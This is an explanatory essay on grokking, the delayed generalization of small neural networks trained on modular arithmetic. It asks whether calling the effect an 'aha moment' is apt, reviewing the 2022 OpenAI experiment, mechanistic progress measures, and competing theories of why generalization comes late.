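# Is grokking an "aha moment"? What happens when a neural network generalizes late

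## What grokking is and why it gets called an "aha moment"

Grokking, or delayed generalization, is a pattern in the training of neural networks. The network fits its training examples early but keeps doing badly on examples it has not seen. Then, long after most engineers would have stopped training, it becomes good at those too. Researchers at OpenAI reported the pattern in January 2022 in very small networks trained on small arithmetic problems. It has since become a popular subject among people who study the internal workings of neural networks and people who write about AI. The writers often describe it as a flash of insight, as if the network had been stuck for a long time and then suddenly understood.

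### A table with holes in it

One small example covers most of the vocabulary. Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a twelve-hour clock, where 11 + 2 = 1. Here is the addition table for a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, with some answers missing.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | | 2 | 3 | |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | | | 0 |
| **2** | | 3 | 4 | | 1 |
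| **3** | 3 | | 0 | 1 | |
| **4** | | 0 | | 2 | |

A neural network uses a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input (a pair such as 3 and 4) into an output (a guess at the sum). The fourteen filled cells are the training set. The training procedure runs through them repeatedly, adjusting the weights at each step to make the guesses slightly less wrong. The eleven empty cells are the test set, which some papers call the validation set. The network never trains on them, so researchers use them to check whether it can do more than reproduce the cells it has seen.

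Accuracy is the share of cells the network gets right. Loss is a finer measure. The network assigns a probability to each of the five possible answers, and the usual loss for this kind of task is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, averaged over the examples. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) gives the full formula. If the right answer's probability for one cell climbs from 5% to 45% while a wrong answer stays at 50%, the loss on that cell falls from about 3.0 to 0.8. The accuracy doesn't change, because the top guess is still wrong.

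A network can get all fourteen training cells right by memorizing them one at a time, but this doesn't help it fill in the blanks. It can also generalize, meaning that its weights carry out something equivalent to the rule, which gives the right answers for the blanks too. Training accuracy is 100% in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Weight decay, a common addition to the training procedure, shrinks every weight a little at each step, which favours solutions that don't depend on large weights.

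A person reading the table already knows that 3 comes after 2. In the OpenAI experiments, the network was given each number as a bare symbol with no internal structure, so anything it learned about the order of the numbers had to come from the pattern of the table.

### The 2022 experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, used tables of this kind, mostly 97 numbers wide. They trained a tiny transformer, the design that underlies today's language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights. They tried around a dozen operations, from addition to combining permutations of five objects. For each run they picked a random fraction of the table as the training set and held back the rest.

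Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y on a 97-hour clock. The division table has 9,312 cells, and the network trained on half of them. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy took nearly 1,000,000. Until about step 100,000, the network's answers on the validation cells were hardly better than picking one of the 97 symbols at random, so the improvement came somewhere between then and the end of the run.

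Meanwhile, the validation loss rose from around step 100 until around step 100,000, and only then fell. Rising loss on unseen data is the textbook sign of overfitting and the usual cue to stop training. A model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on other data.

For this run, Power and colleagues turned off weight decay and raised the limit on training steps to emphasize how late generalization can begin. The delay is shorter in more ordinary cases. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic. All of them memorized their training data within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy, which is at least 26 to 84 times as long.

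The delay between fitting the training set and generalizing depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. For the permutation task, when the training set was around 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training set barely changed, and if anything went down.

When Power and colleagues put a larger share of the table in the training set, the training and validation curves rose more or less together, as they do in most machine learning. The long delay was typical of training sets close to the smallest size that worked at all. Long training also doesn't guarantee grokking. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized the training data but didn't generalize within the step limit, even with 95% of the table to train on.

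The definition has since settled. Bertolotti and Cazzola, whose survey appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in June 2026, divide the process into a memorization phase, a plateau on which neither training nor test performance appears to change, and a generalization phase. They describe the generalization phase as "a sudden increase in test accuracy". In the example they plot, test accuracy starts rising sometime after 1,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and levels off between 4,000 and 8,000. Experts, too, use "sudden" for an increase that can take thousands of epochs.

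### Heinlein's word

The name comes from science fiction. Heinlein (1961), in *Stranger in a Strange Land*, told the story of Valentine Michael Smith, a human whom Martians raise and who then has to make sense of Earth. "Grok" is a Martian verb. Literally it means to drink. Figuratively it means to understand a thing so thoroughly that the observer and the observed merge. (The chatbot Grok has the same word for a name and is otherwise unrelated.)

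Power and colleagues never mention Heinlein or explain why they chose the word "grokking". They put it in quotation marks and use it for the observation that validation accuracy "sometimes suddenly begins to increase" from chance level. In an appendix they also call another team's learning curve "grok-like", which suggests that they were thinking of the curve's shape, though one adjective is weak evidence. Journalists and later researchers added the explanation that the word refers to deep understanding, and Chopra's abstract, for instance, opens with it.

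If the OpenAI team took "grokking" from programmers' slang, "aha moment" is an odd description of it. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker usage, gives the sense of *grok* as "intimate and exhaustive knowledge" and contrasts it with *zen*, a similar understanding "experienced as a single brief flash". Its entry for *zen* calls grokking the "time-extended version". By these definitions, "zen" would be the better word for a network that suddenly learns modular division.

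In the novel itself, grokking is sometimes slow and sometimes quick. Delahoyde's notes on the book, *Robert A. Heinlein*, list "Waiting is, until fullness" among its catchphrases and define grokking as deep mystical understanding, without mentioning speed. But *Grok*, by the word-historian Quinion (2001), quotes a passage in which Smith "grokked at once" that some visiting doctors meant well, and Quinion's own definition calls the understanding "instant".

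At the zoo, Smith, who has never been able to laugh or see why people do, watches a large monkey beat a smaller one and take its peanut. The smaller monkey then beats one smaller still. Smith starts laughing and can't stop. "I grok people!" he tells his companion afterwards, explaining that they laugh because it hurts so much. His long failure followed by an abrupt change closely resembles the 2022 training curve. Heinlein's word refers to deep understanding throughout the book, but the speed varies with the scene, so it doesn't just mean slow contemplation.

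### Lightbulbs and clicks

The story of the discovery has probably helped the metaphor catch on. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, from March 2024, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. A month later, Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* reported, alongside remarks from a talk by Alethea Power, that a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training. In both accounts, the researchers found the result after the fact. Because they saw only that the network had gone from failing at the problem to solving it, it is easy to imagine a flash of insight in between.

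Writers differ in how literally they describe grokking as a flash of insight, and some openly present it as a comparison. MIT Technology Review wrote that models could "all of a sudden just get it, as if a lightbulb had switched on", which hedges the lightbulb but not "just get it". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who signs as Strad used a similar hedge, writing that "It seemed as if the model suddenly shifted its internals". A summary from IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and physics, describes a student who crams answers without learning the concepts until, weeks later, "something clicks", and says this is "roughly" what happens in the network.

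Quanta Magazine used similar language in 2024, writing that the network "seemed to develop an understanding of the problem" and had even "become the solution". But much of the article explains how the change happens, and it quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher who reverse-engineered a network that had grokked, saying that changes that seem sudden can be gradual under the surface. Software Wrighter Lab's *ML Frontier #05*, a blog post from April 2026, makes the same point directly, saying that generalization was developing throughout the plateau.

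Other sources describe the insight as literal, without an "as if". *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, reported that the OpenAI team found their model "suddenly had a lightbulb moment". In the 2026 post *Grokking Explained*, the blogger Papirus has the network "get it" in "a flash of insight" and move from rote memorization to "true conceptual understanding". Papirus also sketches a mechanism, taken from a recent Yale paper, so this language isn't limited to people who skip the mechanism. It also appears in teaching material. *Grokking*, a set of lecture slides for students from Nicolaus Copernicus University, describes a network that "suddenly discovers the rule".

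The least careful coverage also gets facts wrong. Blockchain News' *DeepMind Reveals Grokking in Neural Networks*, which drew on a January 2026 tweet, credits Google's AI lab DeepMind in its headline and OpenAI in its text. Power and all four co-authors were at OpenAI when they did the work for the 2022 paper. The article also says that networks reach near-perfect generalization "in a single epoch". At the batch size Power and colleagues normally used, an epoch of the division task is nine or ten steps, and validation accuracy took hundreds of thousands of steps to reach that level. Aigazine's *DeepMind Reveals Why AI Models Suddenly Jump to 99% Accuracy* describes the model as going "from rote memorization to actual understanding", but by its own figures the crucial jump lasted 1,000 epochs.

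Some people compare grokking to slow kinds of human learning rather than to sudden insight. In the Communications of the ACM article, the engineer Richard Baraniuk compares it to the rule of thumb that expertise takes 10,000 hours of practice. InfoQ's *Looks Good to Me* (2026), a conference report published this month, suggests that it "may mirror" the way one part of the brain, the hippocampus, distils knowledge for another part to use as intuition. These comparisons fit awkwardly with the idea of sudden insight, and the Communications of the ACM article includes both kinds of comparison without remarking on the difference.

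### Three claims in one metaphor

Calling grokking an "aha moment" packs three claims together, and they can come apart.

Calling grokking an "aha moment" implies, among other things, that the change is sudden. Whether it is depends on what you measure, since test accuracy, test loss and the network's weights need not all change at the same time.

Calling grokking an "aha moment" also implies that the network comes to understand something. A change can be abrupt without involving understanding, as when water freezes, and people come to understand many things gradually. Whether the term fits here depends on what the network has at the end of training that it lacked on the plateau, and whether getting the blank cells right is enough to count as understanding.

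The last is that the event resembles human insight, which Quanta Magazine's *How Your Brain Creates 'Aha' Moments and Why They Stick* (2025) describes as a sudden flash with brain activity that neuroscientists can track. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because a network could change abruptly and end up with something that deserves to be called understanding through a process that has little in common with how a person suddenly sees the answer to a puzzle.

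## Whether the network changes suddenly

The best-known plot of grokking makes the change look faster than it was. Power and colleagues drew it with a logarithmic time axis, on which every tenfold increase in training steps takes up the same width. The stretch from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 is therefore as wide as the stretch from step 100 to step 1,000, although it contains a thousand times as many steps.

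On a linear axis, that last stretch would fill nine-tenths of the plot. Almost all of the improvement on the validation cells falls within it, so the jump would become a slope across most of the plot. Training accuracy came close to perfect within the first thousandth of the run, so memorization would look like a vertical line at the left-hand edge and has the better claim to being called sudden.

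A slow rise in accuracy doesn't show what happened during the plateau. The network might have made no useful progress for 100,000 steps and then suddenly learned the rule, or it might have been learning the rule gradually the whole time. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers had to work out what a network computes after it has grokked, then look for parts of that computation earlier in training.

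### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained the network on 30% of them, with weight decay, and tested it on the rest. It fitted the training set quickly but generalized only after around 10,000 epochs.

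The network adds by rotating. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding 50 means turning by 50 places. A full turn leads back to the start, so sums above 112 wrap around automatically. The network uses several such circles, each with its own frequency k. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes around k times.

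For each frequency, writing w for 2πk/113, the computation runs as follows:

1. The network's first set of weights turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles, wa and wb.
2. The middle of the network multiplies and combines these to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle. This is the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and its partner for the sine.
3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer c, which gives cos(w(a+b−c)). If c is right, the two angles coincide and the cosine is 1.
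4. The network adds up the cosines for all its frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

In the main run, the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so the score of a candidate c was roughly the sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) over those five values of k. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between networks.

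For 100 + 50, the ordinary sum is 150, so the right answer is 150 − 113 = 37. The table gives the scores of this answer and three wrong ones, assuming for simplicity that all five frequencies count equally.

| Frequency k | 37 (right) | 38 | 45 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
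| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| **Total** | **5.0** | **−2.0** | **1.4** | **2.6** |

The right answer scores 5 and its neighbour 38 scores about −2. The column for 45 shows why one frequency isn't enough. With k = 14 alone, 45 would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, but k = 35 puts 45 almost on the opposite side of the circle from the right answer. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and its mirror image 21, at about 2.6.

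Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 each responded to the inputs in a pattern that a single frequency could largely explain. Performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted the five key frequencies from the network's output. Deleting everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts outside the circuit were slightly harming performance.

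### Finding the circuit during the plateau

Those two deletions also work on a half-trained network, and Nanda and colleagues turned them into progress measures.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its output. If it is low, the parts of the rotation circuit already present can solve the task on their own, even if the full network still gets unseen pairs wrong.

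Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after only the key frequencies are removed. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should hardly hurt a network that memorizes. If excluded loss is high, the network now depends on the circuit even for examples it could once answer from memory.

With these two curves, the run splits into three phases:

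| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops | keeps falling | levels off |

Circuit formation is the phase that matters for whether grokking is an "aha moment". For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test curves are flat while the network moves from memorized answers to calculated ones on the training examples. Training accuracy does not change because both kinds of answer are correct. On unseen pairs, the circuit already helps, but the memorizing parts of the network add noise to the output. During cleanup, weight decay removes those parts, and test performance rises to match what the circuit could already do.

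In this experiment, each weight update used the whole training set, so one epoch is one update. Circuit formation took 8,000 updates. Cleanup, which includes the supposedly sudden change, took another 4,600, about a third of the time from the start of training to the end of cleanup.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds that grokking has three stages in two-layer networks trained on the same kind of task, and that weight decay prunes the frequencies the final solution doesn't use.

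### How well the gradual account holds up

Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking comes from gradual amplification followed by cleanup, "rather than being a sudden shift". But they also write that test loss "suddenly drops", and in an appendix they call the switch from memorizing to generalizing "abrupt". Both descriptions fit the data. Accuracy can jump merely because it counts only top guesses, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, but here the loss also falls steeply, after barely changing for thousands of epochs.

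The appendix tentatively explains the steepness. The parts of a circuit are useful only in combination. While all of them are crude, improving one hardly lowers the loss, so training improves each part slowly. As each part gets better, improving the others lowers the loss more, and progress accelerates. If that's right, a continuous process can still finish quickly.

The researchers also saw steep drops in loss without grokking. They trained a network to add five-digit numbers, with fresh random examples at every step, so it had nothing to memorize and no gap could open between training and test loss. The loss still fell in distinct steps as the network learned to produce the different digits of the answer. Steep improvement seems to be common when networks learn this kind of task, and grokking differs in how late the improvement comes.

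A more awkward objection is that the measures depend on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies in the finished network, then looked for them in earlier versions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that an explanation confirmed at one point in training may not apply at another. A footnote in the 2023 paper gives a partial answer. One can compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the highest value, without knowing which ones the network will end up using, and the curves are broadly similar. This still requires knowing that the solution will consist of frequencies, which nobody knew before analyzing a finished network.

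An internal signal that moves before test accuracy does also isn't enough to show that a hidden circuit is forming. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) tracked how far a network's neurons had converged on a shared pattern, across 179 runs that grokked. The signal often came before grokking. But memorization of the training set came before grokking in every run, and by a wider margin on average, and nobody would take memorization as a sign of a hidden circuit. Sivasankar withdrew the causal and predictive claims of an earlier version of the paper. The 2023 result is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on timing alone. It also deletes frequencies to show which parts of the output the network's performance depends on.

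What Nanda and colleagues could not do was forecast the drop, and they said so. All five of their main networks finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400 and then generalized at different times. The problem has attracted a lot of work this year, with mixed results:

- In Sivasankar's runs, the time at which the neurons converged was only weakly related to the time of grokking (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement).
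- Mehendale and Chopra, in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested whether an increase in how wave-like the weights are could serve as an alarm. It went off before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked, and also in all seven that never did.
- *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a spike in a different measure before the accuracy rise on two tasks involving sequences of symbols.
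- *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) presents a detector whose warning time depends on where one sets the alarm, and therefore on how many false alarms one accepts.
- *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) goes furthest, with a separate forecast and error range for each run, though one of its own indicators failed when the researchers tried to confirm it.

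Poor forecasts don't make the change sudden. Paint dries gradually, and it's still hard to say to the minute when it will be dry.

### What happens before and after the rise

Researchers have also studied how complicated the weights are. A network stores its weights in matrices, and any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength. Effective rank estimates how many directions have significant strength. It is exactly k if k directions are equally strong and the rest have zero strength. In many networks that grok, effective rank falls around the time test performance improves.

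*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the sudden drop in validation loss "coincides precisely" with the onset of low rank, and suggests that weight decay makes the network generalize by pushing it towards low rank. On this view, the "aha moment" would come from the network becoming simpler.

Mehendale and Chopra's measurements, published in October 2026, make this unlikely. They cover 29 transformers that grokked. The two researchers call the point where test accuracy reaches 95% the "onset" of grokking, which is a confusing name, since by then the rise is nearly over. These are the average timings relative to that point:

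| Steps before (−) or after (+) 95% test accuracy | What happens |
|---|---|
| −3,000 | Test accuracy is at 16% |
| −1,970 | Restricted loss is half-way down |
| −1,890 | Effective rank begins its main fall |
| −1,030 | Excluded loss is half-way up |
| −960 to −740 | The number of directions the output depends on is half-way down, in three of the four matrices examined |
| +905 | Effective rank falls fastest |

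The runs took about 12,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy, and the climb from 16% to 95% took about 3,000 of those steps. That is about a quarter of the time, close to the third that cleanup took in the 2023 experiment.

The steepest fall in effective rank comes about 900 steps after the network has almost finished generalizing, whether that happens early or late in training. The fall begins earlier, but in 28 of the 29 runs it began only after test accuracy had reached 10%. In those runs, the fall can't have started the improvement, which was already under way.

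Mehendale and Chopra also tried to make grokking happen earlier by forcing matrices to have low rank from the start. This involves writing a matrix as a product of two thinner ones, which itself changes the speed of training, so the fair comparison is with a product that has no limit on its rank. Limiting one of the middle-layer matrices to 32 directions made almost no difference to when grokking happened (14,350 steps on average, against 14,100 without the limit). Tighter limits delayed or prevented grokking, even at 16 directions, which is more than the 13 that the finished solution needs. Limiting the matrix that encodes the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. Four of the five runs with that matrix limited to 24 directions grokked slightly sooner than the unlimited ones, but the fifth didn't grok, and the difference is well within the spread between runs.

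These experiments show that low rank from the start doesn't help. They are weaker evidence about whether losing directions late in training helps, because a network may need extra directions while it is still learning a solution that will eventually use only a few.

The 900-step delay can fit Nanda and colleagues' account, in which test performance improves because the memorizing parts are disappearing. On that account the network should simplify during the rise, and Mehendale and Chopra's count of the directions that matter to the output does fall then, at the same time as excluded loss climbs. Effective rank can fall later because it counts every direction with any strength in it, even if the output no longer depends on it. So the memorizing parts stop affecting the answers first, and the leftover weights shrink afterwards. Weight decay in these runs shrinks every weight by a thousandth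 per step, so a weight that nothing else maintains takes about 700 steps to halve. That is roughly consistent with a 900-step lag, although Mehendale and Chopra didn't test this explanation.

The two sets of results don't match perfectly. Mehendale and Chopra read the climb in excluded loss as the removal of memorizing parts, but in the 2023 run it climbed during circuit formation and levelled off during cleanup. In their transformers the two phases seem to overlap, and accuracy is already rising while the circuit is still forming. Even so, much of the circuit formed before most of the rise in accuracy. Three thousand steps before accuracy reached 95%, restricted loss averaged 2.1. Guessing evenly among 97 answers would give about 4.6, so restricted loss had fallen by more than half from that level while the network still got five out of six unseen pairs wrong.

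In other measurements, the simplification appears to happen at a different time. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that in one transformer design, 87% of the fall in the effective rank of the input-encoding matrix had happened by the time the network grokked. In Mehendale and Chopra's similar transformers, 63% of the main fall in a middle-layer matrix came afterwards. Much of the gap arises because Truong's figure includes an early decline in rank that is excluded from the 63%. This decline happens as the random starting weights decay, whether or not the network ever groks. With it included, 78% of the fall in Mehendale and Chopra's input-encoding matrix comes before the 95% mark, which is much closer to Truong's result. The network's design also matters, since the share completed before grokking dropped from 87% to 25% when Truong added layer normalization, a common component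 that rescales the signals passing through a network.

Some networks generalize with no visible cleanup. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler network on the same addition task, without the attention mechanism that defines a transformer. Its effective rank didn't begin to fall until about 6,400 steps after it generalized, and its output depended on about 122 of the 128 available directions both before and after generalization. It also grokked at almost the same time without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' transformers needed weight decay or some other restraint on the weights to grok, but the network in the famous OpenAI plot grokked without weight decay too. The three phases describe one well-studied kind of grokking, and nobody has shown that the OpenAI network went through them.

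## Why generalization comes late

A network that has memorized its training set gets every training example right, so it isn't obvious why more training should change it. The gradual growth of a circuit explains the plateau, but not why the circuit takes so long to form or why it eventually replaces memorized answers that already work. Two explanations from 2023 address these questions, but they give conflicting accounts of weight decay.

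### Circuits that need less weight

Perfect training accuracy still leaves some loss, so training keeps raising the right answer's probability towards 100%. The network computes a score for each candidate answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the right answer's probability means widening the gap between its score and the others. That usually takes larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights.

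*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores from smaller weights. If a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both get the training examples right, but the generalizing one is more efficient, training can reduce both the loss and the weights by strengthening the generalizing circuit and shrinking the memorizing one. Generalization comes late because the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

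To check that these ingredients are enough, they simulated a network made of two fixed lookup tables. One held the right answer to every example, and the other held the right answers only to the training examples. Training adjusted how much each table counted. When the fully correct table needed less weight but was slower to learn, the curves looked like grokking. When that table needed more weight, test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the delay disappeared.

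The theory also predicts that grokking should fail when the training set is too small. A memorizing circuit needs more weight as the training set grows because it has to store each new example, while a circuit that computes the rule already gets new examples right and needs nothing extra. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training-set size, and below that size memorization should be more efficient.

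Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. To study memorization alone, they gave the training examples random answers, so there was no rule to find. These networks needed larger weights to reach a given score as the number of examples grew, but networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation method did not.

A more surprising prediction was that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training them on small subsets of 390 to 1,494 of the 12,769 pairs. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but on small enough subsets the networks lost most of their ability to answer the other pairs. The researchers call this "ungrokking". Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new data, but these networks trained only on pairs they had already seen. The strength of weight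 decay made almost no difference to the subset size at which the collapse occurred. The theory predicts this, because the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched, and a network might get stuck with a mixture of both. This "semi-grokking" was a less firm prediction, because the theory also allowed one circuit to take over completely. In 200 runs with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. Other runs paused before improving further. One reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100%, which doesn't fit well with a single moment of insight.

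Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while ungrokking networks reached 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues also leave open why generalizing circuits are slower to learn.

### Features that change late

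Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a reason for the slowness. A network's weights usually start as random numbers. If training moves them only slightly, the output for an input x stays close to a linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The term ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight moved a little. These sensitivities act as the network's features. In lazy training, the approximation holds, so the features keep their random starting values and training only changes how much each one contributes to the output. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

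On this account, the network first fits the training set using the features it started with. If these don't suit the task, it does badly on unseen examples until it learns better features. The delay depends on how well the starting features match the task and how soon they change.

How long training stays lazy, with the features hardly changing, depends on the output scale α, a number that multiplies the network's output. If α is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output enough to fit the training set, so training stays lazy for longer. If α is small, the weights have to move further, and the features change early.

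Kumar and colleagues' main experiment uses a task simple enough to analyze mathematically. Each input x is a list of D random numbers, and the target is half the square of a weighted sum of them, y = ½(β·x)². The network averages the outputs of many units, each of which computes h + (ε/2)h² from its own weighted sum h of the inputs. When ε is small, the network's starting features are almost entirely linear. These features suit the task badly because the target has no linear part.

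Learning this target takes on the order of D² examples with the starting features, but on the order of D if the network changes its features. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constants. With a training set between those sizes, a network can fit its examples with its starting features but can generalize only by learning new ones. In one comparison, a network trained on 50 examples never generalized, and one trained on 120 grokked. With 500 examples, the training and test losses fell together.

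The change of approach is visible in the test loss, which rises at first because the network is fitting a linear function that works only on the training examples. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the network's weights begin to line up with β and the test loss falls. Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and the total size of the weights rose throughout. They also saw grokking with growing weights in a two-layer network learning addition modulo 23.

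They then changed only α in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Larger values lengthened the delay. At α = 0.15 the delay disappeared, and the test loss fell along with the training loss.

This is good evidence that α controls the delay, but weaker evidence that lazy training causes it in that transformer. When Kumar and colleagues compared the transformer with its linear approximation, the two diverged early in training, yet the transformer still grokked late. They conclude that a lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary. The α result also fits the circuit account, because the delay in Varma and colleagues' simulation disappeared when both tables were equally quick to learn.

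### The dispute over weight decay

In both accounts, the network has a fast way of fitting the training set and a slower way that generalizes. They differ on why it moves from the first to the second. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay drives the change because the generalizing solution needs smaller weights. But in Kumar and colleagues' two examples, the network generalized late without weight decay and ended with larger weights than it started with. Those networks were trained on squared error, which gives the outputs a fixed target, so growing confidence alone doesn't explain the larger weights.

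In the older experiments, Nanda and colleagues' transformers needed a restraint on the weights, but the best-known OpenAI run didn't. On the permutation task, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most other changes they tried. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values instead of towards zero worked nearly as well, which is hard to explain by small weights alone.

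Weight decay therefore strongly aids generalization but is not required for it. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking is slower and harder to produce without weight decay. But their theory predicted ungrokking in advance, and the lazy-to-rich account does not obviously explain why a network that has already learned good features should lose them when its training set shrinks.

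Kumar and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the findings, which they describe as speculative. Lazy training requires the weights to move in a coordinated way that leaves the features unchanged. Weight decay shrinks every weight regardless, which disturbs that coordination and pushes the network into rich training. If so, stronger weight decay should shorten the delay and a larger α should restore it. They found both effects in the transformer:

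| Output scale α | Weight decay | Delay before generalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Long |
| 0.5 | 5 | None |
| 1.4 | 5 | Long again |

### Two theories from 2026

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, turned this suggestion into a mathematical theory. They start from the small error that weight decay leaves behind after the network has fitted its training set, because it holds the outputs slightly short of their targets. For a two-layer network with fixed features, the fraction of each part of the target that remains unlearned is

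2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

Here λ is the weight decay, suitably scaled, and Λ measures how strongly the current features support that part of the target. About 2% of that part remains unlearned if Λ is 100 times λ, and half if Λ is twice λ. The network therefore learns least in the parts of the target that its starting features represent worst.

This leftover error keeps changing the features after training accuracy has reached 100%. In modular addition, it strengthens the features for the frequencies that the rotation method needs, while weight decay weakens all features. Once the useful features are strong enough, many held-out answers become correct at around the same time, so accuracy can jump even though the features grow smoothly.

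The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the weight decay. Doubling either should roughly halve the delay, up to a point. Very strong weight decay should stop the network from generalizing or even fitting its training set. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 simple networks and 1,890 transformers on addition modulo 23 and found this pattern in both, although they fitted the positions of the predicted boundaries to the data.

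The timing alone doesn't show that changing features cause the delay, because linear models with fixed features can follow the same inverse rule. Pracher and colleagues found stronger evidence in a separate experiment, where better features early in training brought generalization forward. They trained 40 pairs of networks with identical data and starting weights. Only for the first 3,000 updates, they pushed one member of each pair towards the feature pattern of a network they had already trained. The pushed networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

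Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, explain the delay by shrinking weights alone. In their formula, it is proportional to

log(size of memorizing weights² / size of generalizing weights²) / (learning rate × weight decay)

If the learning rate times weight decay is 0.001 and the logarithm equals 2, the predicted delay is about 2,000 steps, up to a constant factor. The inverse relationships held well across 293 runs. But the derivation treats the network as approximately linear during the delay, whereas Pracher and colleagues' explanation depends on the network's features changing. Since both theories predict nearly the same timing, measuring more delays won't show which is right.

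Neither theory covers the famous OpenAI run or Kumar and colleagues' examples, because both need weight decay.

### A delay that experimenters can set

The size of the network matters too. Song and Ye (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. For each size, they also measured how long a network took to memorize an equally large set of random answers. Memorization time depended mainly on how much of the network's storage capacity the answers would fill. Their fitted formula gives about 3,100 epochs for answers that would fill half the capacity and about 21 for answers that would fill a twentieth.

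Small networks therefore memorize slowly. Many of those in the study learned the rule first and generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. Delays became consistent at roughly the network size where memorizing becomes faster than generalizing.

An experimenter can lengthen, shorten or remove the wait by changing the amount of data, the output scale, the weight decay or the size of the network. This weakens the "aha moment" description, which relies largely on the wait being long. The transformer with α = 0.15 learned the same modular addition as the one that grokked, but its training and test curves fell together, and nobody would have described that as a flash of insight. The long plateau shows that memorizing was much faster than generalizing under the chosen settings, but not that the network was stuck until it had a sudden insight.

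### Do language models grok?

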